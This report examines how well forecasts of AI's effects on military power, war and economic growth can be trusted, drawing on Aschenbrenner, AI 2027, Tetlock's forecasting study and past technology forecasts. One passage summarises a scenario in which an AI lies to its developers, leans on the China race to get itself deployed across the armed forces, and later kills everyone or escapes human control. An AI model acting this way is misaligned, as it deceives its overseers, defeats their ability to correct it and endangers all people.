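The errors in past climate scenarios came mostly from predictions of what people would do, rather than from the physics. Forecasts of how AI will change the balance of power depend even more on predicting human decisions. A forecaster has to judge what AI will be able to do, what governments will believe about their rivals, how fast armed forces will change, and whether leaders will fight, bargain or wait.

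### How a lead in AI could become a lead in power

In most scenarios one country gets ahead in AI and uses it to speed up research, build better weapons and enlarge its economy. Other countries expect this and can race to catch up, steal the technology, bargain for a share of it, or attack before the leader becomes too strong. The leader prevails only if it keeps its lead long enough to turn software into weapons or wealth.

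In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, and he thinks even a few months might be enough. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

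Suppose AI makes military research s times as fast, and one country gets that AI L years before its rival. During those L years, the leader makes s × L years of ordinary progress and the rival, still working at the old pace, makes L, so the leader gains (s − 1) × L years on its rival.

| Speed-up of military research | Gain from a 6-month lead | Gain from a 1-year lead | Gain from a 3-year lead |
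|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.5 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10-fold | 4.5 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 40-fold | 19.5 years | 39 years | 117 years |

If research goes ten times as fast, a three-year lead reproduces the Gulf War gap, but a one-year lead falls far short. A six-month lead would be enough only if research went about 40 times as fast.

The leader also has to build what it invents. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines planned by the United States first went on patrol, sensor science would be fifty years beyond the level that planners expected at the end of the submarine's life. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that weapons could become obsolete very quickly. In *IV. The Project*,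 another essay in *Situational Awareness*, he expects the whole American arsenal to become obsolete by the early 2030s. But to find those submarines, a rival would have to manufacture the new sensors and spread them across the oceans, which takes time however good the science is. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories too, so his military forecast depends on his forecast of explosive growth.

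He also doubts that America's lead will last. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it may be able to power larger data centres. He also thinks American AI companies are so badly guarded that China could steal their methods or finished models. His forecast of American dominance therefore depends on much tighter security.

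### The race in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors tell the same story in more detail in *AI 2027*. So far, AI capabilities have advanced more slowly than they predicted. In the scenario, China is short of chips in 2026 and puts nearly all its new ones into a single site, which holds about 10% of the world's AI computing power, only as much as one leading American company has. In early 2027 China steals the best American model. The American government discovers the theft and becomes more involved in the company that built the model.

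Researchers at the company then find that their AI has been lying to them. China is only a few months behind, and a small group of executives and defence officials must decide whether to slow down. If they don't, the government spreads the AI through its armed forces, partly because the AI keeps citing the race with China, and the AI later kills everyone with a biological weapon. If they do slow down, the United States merges its leading AI projects and builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers. It then makes a deal with China's superintelligence, which is weaker and out of human control.

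Even in this scenario, the United States does not simply defeat China. In one ending the AI takes over, and in the other a committee of company leaders and officials holds power over everyone, including other Americans.

According to the scenario, a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". This holds only if the leader's advantage becomes decisive, which is disputed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* instead has several American companies close together in the lead, with China more than six months behind. China steals a model in both scenarios, but the same group wrote both, so the repetition isn't further evidence that theft is likely.

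Some military writers also accept that AI will decide the contest. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, calls for a new philosophy of war so that the "Free World" can win the race to AGI.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. A plan to disarm a nuclear power could never be tested under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep weapon controls off computer networks and find other ways to deliver the weapons. In his view, even a country that AGI had made far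 richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view. He expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remains. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which defenders shot down "99%" of 300 missiles, as a sign of what superior defences can do.

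In a nuclear war, intercepting 99% of warheads isn't good enough, because three out of 300 would still get through. Even if each warhead had a 0.1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Few governments would risk a major city on those odds. The Gulf War is also a poor guide because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

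Fearon has the stronger case, at least while nuclear powers keep adapting their forces. But his argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them, and it doesn't rule out one country becoming much richer than the rest. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, or turn societies against themselves.

War could follow even if Fearon is right about the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might strike first because it wrongly feared that a rival was about to neutralise its missiles. Anyone forecasting war or peace therefore also has to forecast leaders' beliefs, which tests of AI systems can't help predict.

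Experts disagree about whether faster AI progress makes war more likely, so people who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about its effect on peace. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long approach to AGI during which governments can't tell how close their rivals are, so reaching it sooner could make the world safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

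Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful, since each side would gain so much by breaking it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also expect ordinary arms control to fail, but for another reason. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to join because outsiders would lose access to valuable markets. This is a reasonable argument that some deals could last, although it's easier to see why companies would join than why two hostile armies would.

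### Slow adoption

Pruet and his co-authors interviewed senior figures in national security, many of whom said the decisive question was whether armed forces could absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared AI to a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". None of the interviewees felt confident they could predict how AI would change international security.

Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a single day as all the books ever written. In February 2026, they wrote that output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power. Either the AI was not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use it. If AI was too weak, a better model could change the balance of power suddenly, and models have improved a great deal since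 February. If the obstacle was how institutions used AI, the change will be slower, and a country that is behind in AI could gain by adopting it better.

The CNAS study of superpowers and AGI likewise concluded that a state would have to apply the technology well to benefit from it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios without predicting which will happen. They include a plateau in AI's abilities, growing corporate power, competition between states and a rapid takeoff. Such a wide range is useful for planning, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

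### Scoring Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner published his series in June 2024 and put dates on many of its predictions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review on a personal website, compares them with the evidence up to 21 May 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence by spring 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical and commercial** | | |
| A test of graduate-level science will fall within one or two generations of models | The best score rose from 60% to 94% | Right |
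| Models will gain greatly from thinking for longer | OpenAI released the first such model within months | Right |
| Power, not chips, will hold back American data centres | Buyers wait up to six years for large gas turbines | Mostly right |
| AI will bring big technology companies over $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together were at $54 billion | Late |
| Some companies will be worth $10 trillion by about the same time | Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion | Late |
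| **Political** | | |
| The leading AI companies will merge into a national project by 2027 or 2028 | They were still competitors | Not so far |
| Congress will spend trillions on chips and power | It had not | Not so far |
| Democracies will form a coalition to build AGI | They had not | Not so far |
| The United States will tighten its controls on chip exports | It loosened them | The opposite so far |

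Aschenbrenner's prediction of $100 billion in AI revenue may turn out to be only slightly late. *Chronicles of an Allocator*, published by CAIA, an association of investment professionals, gives annualised revenue in April 2026 of $24 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Around the end of 2025, those two companies and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion. At that pace they would pass $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. But Aschenbrenner was writing about big technology companies, and Google's AI revenue had not reached $100 billion by May.

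Investment has run ahead of his projections. According to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, the five largest cloud companies will probably spend about $800 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than their operations bring in. It also reports an estimate that data centres built up to 2032 would need about $3.7 trillion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return. That is almost 70 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were making in April, so his accuracy up to 2026 is weak evidence that spending will keep rising.

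None of the political predictions had come true. In May 2025 the American government scrapped a rule that restricted exports of AI chips, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The closest was an order in November 2025 that compared a programme of AI research at national laboratories to the Manhattan Project, but it did not merge any companies.

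Aschenbrenner also seems to have been wrong about how China would catch up. According to the review, Chinese companies relied on published research and reverse engineering, not on stolen models. This finding is less certain than the others because a successful theft might stay secret for years.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the political predictions, because most of the technical ones had earlier deadlines. Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and a government project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. He also predicts that the government will seem inactive until it suddenly acts, as it did in the Covid pandemic. If so, inaction in 2026 is not evidence against his forecast, but almost nothing that happens before the 2028 deadline could be. The export controls are more informative, because policy moved in the opposite direction from his prediction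 while AI advanced about as fast as he had expected.

The review's author attributes the difference to computing and energy use following steady trends, whereas politics depends on elections, changes of leader and shifting alliances. This is plausible, but it rests on a handful of predictions by one person, and the reviewer concedes that anyone could have worked out most of the technical ones from specialist industry reports. Aschenbrenner describes his method as telling the "modal story", the single most likely course of events. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his predictions.

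Two months after the series came out, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenged the assumptions behind the series' predicted date for AGI. That date has not yet passed, but so far the technical half of the argument has held up better than the political half.

Aschenbrenner says in a profile published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) that he founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He has money at stake, which suggests that he believes his forecasts, but he also gains if other investors come to share them. One trade he has described is a long-shot bet that interest rates will rise above 10% after inflation. Ten-year rates after inflation were about 2% in mid-2024 and no higher than 2.4% in May 2026.

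### A 25-year test of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that reached 25 years into the future, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. These are better evidence of how well experts foresee politics decades ahead than two years of one man's predictions, which can't show this.

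Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated how likely particular countries were to lose territory to a secessionist movement or change a border with a neighbour. Each person gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally. The 1988 group had 4 experts on nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group had 11 on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

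The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. They also left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a change occurred within 25 years | 5 of 42 (12%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Brier score of experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score of non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Brier score for always stating the base rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
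| Brier score for always predicting no change | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts' average 25-year probability where a change occurred | 72% | 37% |
| Experts' average 25-year probability where none occurred | 9% | 14% |

The Brier scores are averages over all three periods. On nuclear weapons, experts clearly beat non-experts, who gave the countries that did change an average probability of change of only 52% for the 25-year period. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts, and the small gap between them could easily be due to chance. Both groups still beat the base rate on borders, even though the researchers calculated it from what later happened, which nobody could have known in advance. Long-range political forecasts can therefore have some skill, at least on questions like these.

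Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. Each extra year added about 0.005 to the error, measured by Brier score, for forecasts about borders and 0.002 for those about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend and found that border forecasts made a little over fifty years ahead would be no better than always saying 50%. The trend is based on only three periods, so it is weak evidence about the fourth decade, let alone the sixth, but it gives no reason for confidence in forecasts of politics in 2100.

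Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead. This is a reason to trust the median forecast in a broad survey more than any one writer's scenario.

The study has serious weaknesses, and Tetlock and his co-authors are frank about them:

- The samples are tiny, and the five nuclear changes are really three events. India counts once, while Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups forecast them.
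- Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The scale could not separate a risk of 1% from one of 4%.
- They worked fast, at roughly a minute per country.
- By the researchers' own account, they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Forecasters first answered the border questions in 1997, after the Soviet Union and most of Yugoslavia had already broken up. This timing left even fewer border changes to predict, and it means the study can't show whether forecasters would have foreseen the largest redrawing of borders in recent decades.

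### Whether the result applies to AI

There is a fair case that the record of past political forecasts applies to forecasts about AI, because much of what AI would have to alter changes slowly. States keep submarines for decades, and alliances and borders often last longer. If military organisations adopt AI as slowly as Danzig fears, base rates from the past will remain a good starting point.

The nuclear questions, which were about which states would acquire a powerful technology, are also quite similar to some questions about AI. The experts knew which countries had weapons programmes, which of them felt threatened, and which might give in to pressure or accept reassurance. In 1997, one forecaster singled out India, Pakistan and North Korea for roughly these reasons. Chip factories, power stations and large data centres are also visible years ahead, so experts may have some skill at predicting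 which countries will be able to build the best AI in 2035.

But the analogy has limits. The physics of the bomb was fifty years old by 1997, whereas AI's abilities change every few months. Governments can guard the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and inspectors can count it, but a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. It is also much easier to forecast who will have a technology than what they will achieve with it, and Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about the second question.

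A larger problem is that the best forecasters in the study tended to assume a steady risk. If a border has a 5% chance of changing in any five-year period, its chance of changing within 25 years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Most people adjust too little for longer periods, and the nuclear experts came closest to the correct calculation. But if AI sped events up after the first five years and raised the risk to 25% in each later period, the chance over 25 years would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.75⁴, or about 70%. Someone who reasoned perfectly from the past would still have said 23%. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that their most accurate forecasters would be especially vulnerable to such a sudden change.

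Faster change would also make shorter forecasts less accurate. If AI compressed 25 years of political change into five, a five-year forecast about borders might be as inaccurate as a 25-year forecast is now. In the study, Brier scores worsened from 0.06 for five-year forecasts to 0.15 for 25-year forecasts.

The test is more relevant if AI's political effects are gradual than if they are transformative. But in a world that changed that fast, nobody's record would be much of a guide, and predictions of American dominance would have no better support than predictions that little will change. Even on borders, which the researchers chose because they change slowly, specialists had no advantage over other educated people. Predicting which country will dominate after superintelligence is harder, and there is no base rate for it.

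The study's forecasts of nuclear war show how a good record can be misleading. In 1997 the experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. None occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred in those ten years, the experts' Brier score for the two periods up to 2022 would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Whoever gives a rare upheaval the lowest probability will score best as long as it doesn't happen, whether or not they were right about the risk. The same applies to anyone who gives AI little chance of overturning the balance of power.

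## How forecasts of earlier technologies and of long-run growth turned out

Most forecasts of how electricity, nuclear power and computers would change the world can now be checked against what happened. In the large studies that report a success rate, between a third and a half of forecasts were right. Forecasters predicted new machines better than they predicted how people would use them, which is a bad sign for forecasts of AI's effects.

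### The year 2000, as seen from 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the accuracy of each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade in the top two categories, which counted as accurate. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected businesses to use computers everywhere and satellites to broadcast directly to homes. They wrongly expected people to hibernate for months and engineers to dig mines with nuclear explosives.

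About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with 50% or fewer in each of the other eight fields, such as defence and transport. Albright explains that computing equipment was already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and the trend continued. AI depends on similar trends in computing power, so forecasts of its capabilities may also be more accurate than most.

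Extending a trend produces a good forecast only if the trend lasts. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The blogger Luu points out that the actual rise was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that it was not accelerating.

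Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely before 2000. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives a good reason to reject a milder reading of Kahn and Wiener's wording. They made a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to 83%, so they must have put the main 100 above that. Even at exactly 83%, their score would have been 0.39.

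### Why effects are harder to foresee than inventions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions, which numbered 1,556 according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), had come true or were coming true. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This is the study's most important result for AI, because forecasts of how AI will change economic growth, warming and the balance of power are predictions of a technology's effects.

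A later study of three science fiction writers points the same way. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes how Arb Research collected predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and graded those that looked at least 30 years ahead. The graders separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Leaving out ambiguous cases, the shares that came true were:

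| Writer | Predictions about technology | Predictions about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 |
| Clarke | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 |
| Heinlein | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 |

All three did worse at predicting effects than at predicting technology. Together, they got 51% of their predictions about technology right and 35% of those about effects. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and many of the predictions had no date, so the graders had to assume one. But it is reassuring that Wise found the same pattern with different forecasters and graders.

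Part of the explanation is that a forecast of a technology's effects comes true only if the technology arrives and then has the predicted consequences. If half of all predicted technologies arrive, and forecasters are right about the consequences of 70% of those, only 35% of their predictions about effects come true.

Effects also depend on people's choices, while physics limits what a machine can do. People can use the same motor to move a factory out of a city or to bring more workers into the city. Forecasters may also predict the effects they hope for. Or they may describe effects more vaguely than machines, so graders reject more of their forecasts about effects.

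Wise also found that predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change, so AI sceptics can't claim that expecting little change has been more reliable. Wise's abstract reports no benefit from expertise in the specific subject, while Armstrong describes a slight one.

Karnofsky believes that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the novelists' forecasts, because they draw on large surveys, thousands of hours of research and explicit probabilities. Explicit probabilities should at least prevent overconfidence like Kahn and Wiener's. It is less clear that the surveys and research make forecasts of AI's effects more accurate, since specialists in Wise's sample did hardly better than anyone else.

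### What makes a technology forecast accurate

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast, including its method, subject and country of origin, and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, as were those made with quantitative methods such as extending trends. Experts were most successful at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when.

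New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 extension of the original sample from 310 forecasts to 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends and those covering short periods were again more accurate, but the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right. Much of the accuracy seemed to come from luck or from features they had not recorded.

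Carie Mullins, who worked on both studies, later checked 435 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). They came from 16 well-known reports, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. About 35% of the forecasts were right overall, with rates of 37% for technology, 41% for population and only 18% for the economy. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as those 10 years ahead, which seems to contradict Fye and colleagues.

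The scoring rule may explain the contradiction, because it allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. Mullins counted an event as correctly predicted if the timing error was no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 counted as correct if it happened between 1991 and 2009.

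Open Philanthropy, which paid for this study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and this gave strange results in many cases. Muehlhauser's review for the organisation also lists general obstacles to learning from old forecasts, besides vague wording, missing probabilities and the lack of a simple method for comparison:

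- **Missing data.** A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted people aged 15 and over, and the two disagreed substantially.
- **Weak incentives.** Forecasters had little reason to be careful if nobody planned to check their work.
- **No experiments.** Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. Quantitative forecasts may have done better partly because people used numbers for questions that were easier to begin with.
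- **Doubtful relevance.** A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

Graders can also disagree widely. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that, by a generous standard, about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Wise's comparison between technologies and effects is more trustworthy than any overall rate because it comes from a single study.

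### Electricity

Forecasters correctly predicted much of the electrical equipment. According to *Electrical futures past*, many of the devices in Edward Bellamy's 1888 novel *Looking Backward*, including labour-saving gadgets and music on demand, now exist, but not every part of his ideal society does.

Many people expected electricity to draw people out of the cities. The Spectator (1902) predicted that cheap power would revive village industries that had lost out to city factories. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes several bolder predictions from the 1920s and 1930s. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told legislators in 1925 that electricity would end slums and the crowding of workers into huge factories. Henry Ford thought that no factory should need more than a thousand workers, and he set up small water-powered workshops in Michigan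 villages, including one that employed 17 men.

Cities kept growing. Electric lifts made tall buildings practical, and underground trains brought in more workers each morning. The owners of city factories and property used the new technology to strengthen what they already had. Many factories and families did later move to the suburbs, so the forecasters were partly right, but few of the people who moved became the farming craftsmen Ford had imagined.

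In the early 1930s, the critic Lewis Mumford forecast that industrial power would pass from the coal-rich countries of Europe and North America to Asia, Africa and South America, which had more water power. China did become the world's largest manufacturer, but mainly by burning coal. A grader could reasonably mark the forecast right for Asia, although its reasoning was wrong.

Electricity had a large but delayed effect on productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electric motors supplied just over half of manufacturing's mechanical power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

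Factory owners delayed the switch to electricity because replacing a working factory could cost more than it saved. Suppose an old steam-powered factory can make a product for $80 in wages, fuel and materials, while a new electric one could make it for $60. If repaying the cost of the new building adds $30 to each product, the total is $90, so the owner keeps the old factory until it wears out. Many owners instead attached electric motors to their existing machinery, which brought only part of the benefit.

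The full gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts to carry power from a central engine, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. David and Wright attribute only part of the gain to electricity. Power also became cheaper after regional grids replaced small local generators, and the end of mass immigration from Europe raised wages, which pushed firms to train their workers and use them better.

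### Computers

By the 1980s computers were as common in business as Kahn and Wiener had predicted, yet American total factor productivity (TFP) growth had fallen to historic lows. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Paul David suggested that it was too soon to expect a gain. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he pointed out that in 1900 the electric bulb and the first power stations were about 20 years old, roughly the age of the microprocessor when he wrote. Figures in David and Wright's paper support his view. Computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, but 13.8% by 1990. The personal computer's flexibility was also a drawback at first, because firms had to adapt a general machine to each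 job.

American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, but it slowed again about ten years later. By contrast, David and Wright credit the surge of the 1920s with helping to start an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The history of electricity was therefore useful for predicting the delay before computers raised productivity, but not how long the gain would last. David and Wright had warned against predicting the computer's path from the dynamo's, because it would depend on future business decisions and public policy.

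### Nuclear power

In 1967 forecasters expected installed power in the European Economic Community to grow from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. Open Philanthropy lists this forecast as an example of precise wording. The figures must refer to nuclear power, because the Community's total generating capacity was already far larger. The six countries that were members in 1967 had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear power in 2000, about a quarter of the forecast amount.

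The reactors worked, and capacity grew by about 11% a year for three decades, but meeting the forecast would have required almost 17%. Electricity demand after the oil crises of the 1970s grew more slowly than planners had expected, reactors became more expensive, and accidents turned many voters against them. France built enough reactors to supply about three-quarters of its electricity, while Italy closed all its reactors after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Both countries had access to the same technology, so even a perfect forecast of what reactors could do would not have been enough to predict how many each country would build.

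People in the 1950s expected energy to become extremely cheap, and Wang suggests in *Technological predictions* that many of the period's other failed predictions might have worked out if it had. In 1960, for example, Clarke imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract copper and other metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century.

Forecasts of nuclear power were too optimistic, but that error isn't necessarily typical. Solar power became cheap much faster than energy modellers had projected.

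### Long-run economic growth

Economic forecasts had the worst record in Mullins's study, with 17 of 91 correct. The scoring rule was not especially strict. For example, if a forecast said an economy would reach a certain size in 20 years, which required growth of 3% a year, it would count as correct if the economy reached that size up to six years early or late. Average growth could therefore be anywhere between about 2.3% and 4.3% a year.

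However, not all 91 forecasts were about growth, and more than half came from scenario exercises. Such exercises often describe several futures that can't all happen, in which case some forecasts were bound to miss. The 18% success rate therefore probably understates how well economists can forecast growth when asked for a single best estimate. But Nordhaus and Barrage call the history of output projections from Nordhaus's own models a disaster.

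Growth rates often change by a percentage point or more from one generation to the next. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973 and by about 3% a year over the next 25 years. A forecast that extended the earlier rate would have overestimated the economy's size at the end of those 25 years by 27%. The error would have been much larger for Japan, where income per person grew by nearly 5% a year in the 25 years before 1990 and by less than 1% a year in the 25 years after. The same method would have predicted an income per person about two and a half times the actual figure.

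These examples suggest a rough way to calculate how wide a forecast's range should be. If the central forecast is growth of 2% a year, the typical error in the average rate over 25 years is one percentage point, and errors follow a bell curve, then a range of about 0.4% to 3.6% should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Over longer periods, generations of fast and slow growth may partly cancel out, or a change in the growth rate may persist. The table shows how many times larger the economy would be at the top of the range than at the bottom.

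| Years ahead | If fast and slow periods cancel out | If changes persist |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 11 |

The estimate of the typical error is a judgement based on a few cases, and the ranges would be narrower for the world as a whole, because booms in some countries offset slumps in others. Even so, Welch's 99% range for world income per person in 2100 looks too narrow, since its top is only about twice its bottom. The range in the original SSPs, where the highest income is almost seven times the lowest, seems closer to the real uncertainty.

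An ordinary error in forecasting growth can therefore be as large as the effect that many economists expect from AI. In Karger and colleagues' survey, assuming rapid AI progress raised the median growth forecast for the late 2040s by one percentage point. If growth turns out to be 3.5%, economists may still disagree in 2050 about how much of it AI caused.

Explosive growth would be easy to recognize if it happened, but we can't judge how likely it is from forecast ranges based on past growth. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would always keep most people close to subsistence. That was a fair summary of nearly all earlier history, but it soon stopped being true in Britain.

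### Whether AI has a precedent

Many economists treat AI as one more general-purpose technology, and it fits the usual definition well. If it follows the pattern of electricity, firms will spend years reorganising before productivity surges, and the surge will be modest by the standards of *Situational Awareness*. Even during the surge of the 1920s, total factor productivity across the American private economy rose by only 22%, or 2% a year.

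The evidence so far fits this pattern, since AI use is spreading quickly but most firms still use it lightly or not at all. However, the category of general-purpose technologies is very loose. Economists have put waterwheels, lasers and the factory system in it, and David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough to contain so many revolutions. Because the category includes both lasers and electricity, placing AI in it gives little indication of how large AI's effects will be.

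Effects also vary between countries with the same technology. Britain built its national grid later than the United States built its large regional networks, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet TFP in British manufacturing grew only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate for the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that this was because American firms had more experience of coping with high wages and American high schools supplied more workers who could easily learn new routines. A country that adopts AI late might therefore catch up quickly in its use of AI but still gain much less from it.

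Others compare AI with the industrial revolution. Steam engines replaced human and animal muscle in many kinds of work, and AI could similarly replace human thinking. On this view, AI would bring a lasting rise in the growth rate, which Ye and colleagues assume in their higher outlook. But there has been only one such upheaval, or two if farming counts, so any figure taken from it is close to a guess. It was also slow, with British income per person growing by well under 1% a year for decades after 1760. The comparison therefore supports forecasts of a very different world by 2100 much better than by 2035.

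A third group thinks no past technology is a fair comparison, because none could do research. People took decades to work out how best to use dynamos, including by designing single-storey factories. AI could help find its own best uses, design the robots it needs and improve the next generation of AI. In November 2026 it contributed crucial steps to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AI can do most research, the long delays of the past may not recur, and growth could feed on itself, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's models.

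This is a real difference, but it would not have removed most of the delay in electrification. A clever adviser would have helped factory owners who had never thought of the new layout. Owners with serviceable steam-powered buildings would still have kept them, because replacing them did not pay. Cheap power also required regional grids and political changes that freed utilities from town governments' control. AI would shorten such delays only if its advantage were large enough. In the factory example, the owner would rebuild at once if the new plant's running costs were $40 instead of $60, because the total would then be $70, less than the old plant's $80.

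Enthusiasts also called earlier technologies unprecedented. Pinchot told legislators that electricity was mightier than steam, and later writers promised similar revolutions from nuclear power and space flight. The claim about AI is more specific than most of these, and researchers can test it by measuring whether AI speeds up science and engineering.

The history of electricity and computers is probably the best guide to how quickly firms, power companies and armies will reorganise around AI while people still make the decisions. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if AI did most research and also ran the factories. Anyone who expects AI to do both has good reason to set that history aside, but then can't use it to support a particular growth rate, whether 5% or 30%.

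## Whether accurate short-run forecasters are right about the long run

Readers can't learn from history how much AI will have changed the world by 2050, so they might instead trust the people who have forecast recent years best. That makes sense only if skill at short-run forecasting carries over to the long run. In the largest test so far, good and bad forecasters of the next three years had about the same views on the rest of the century.

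### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

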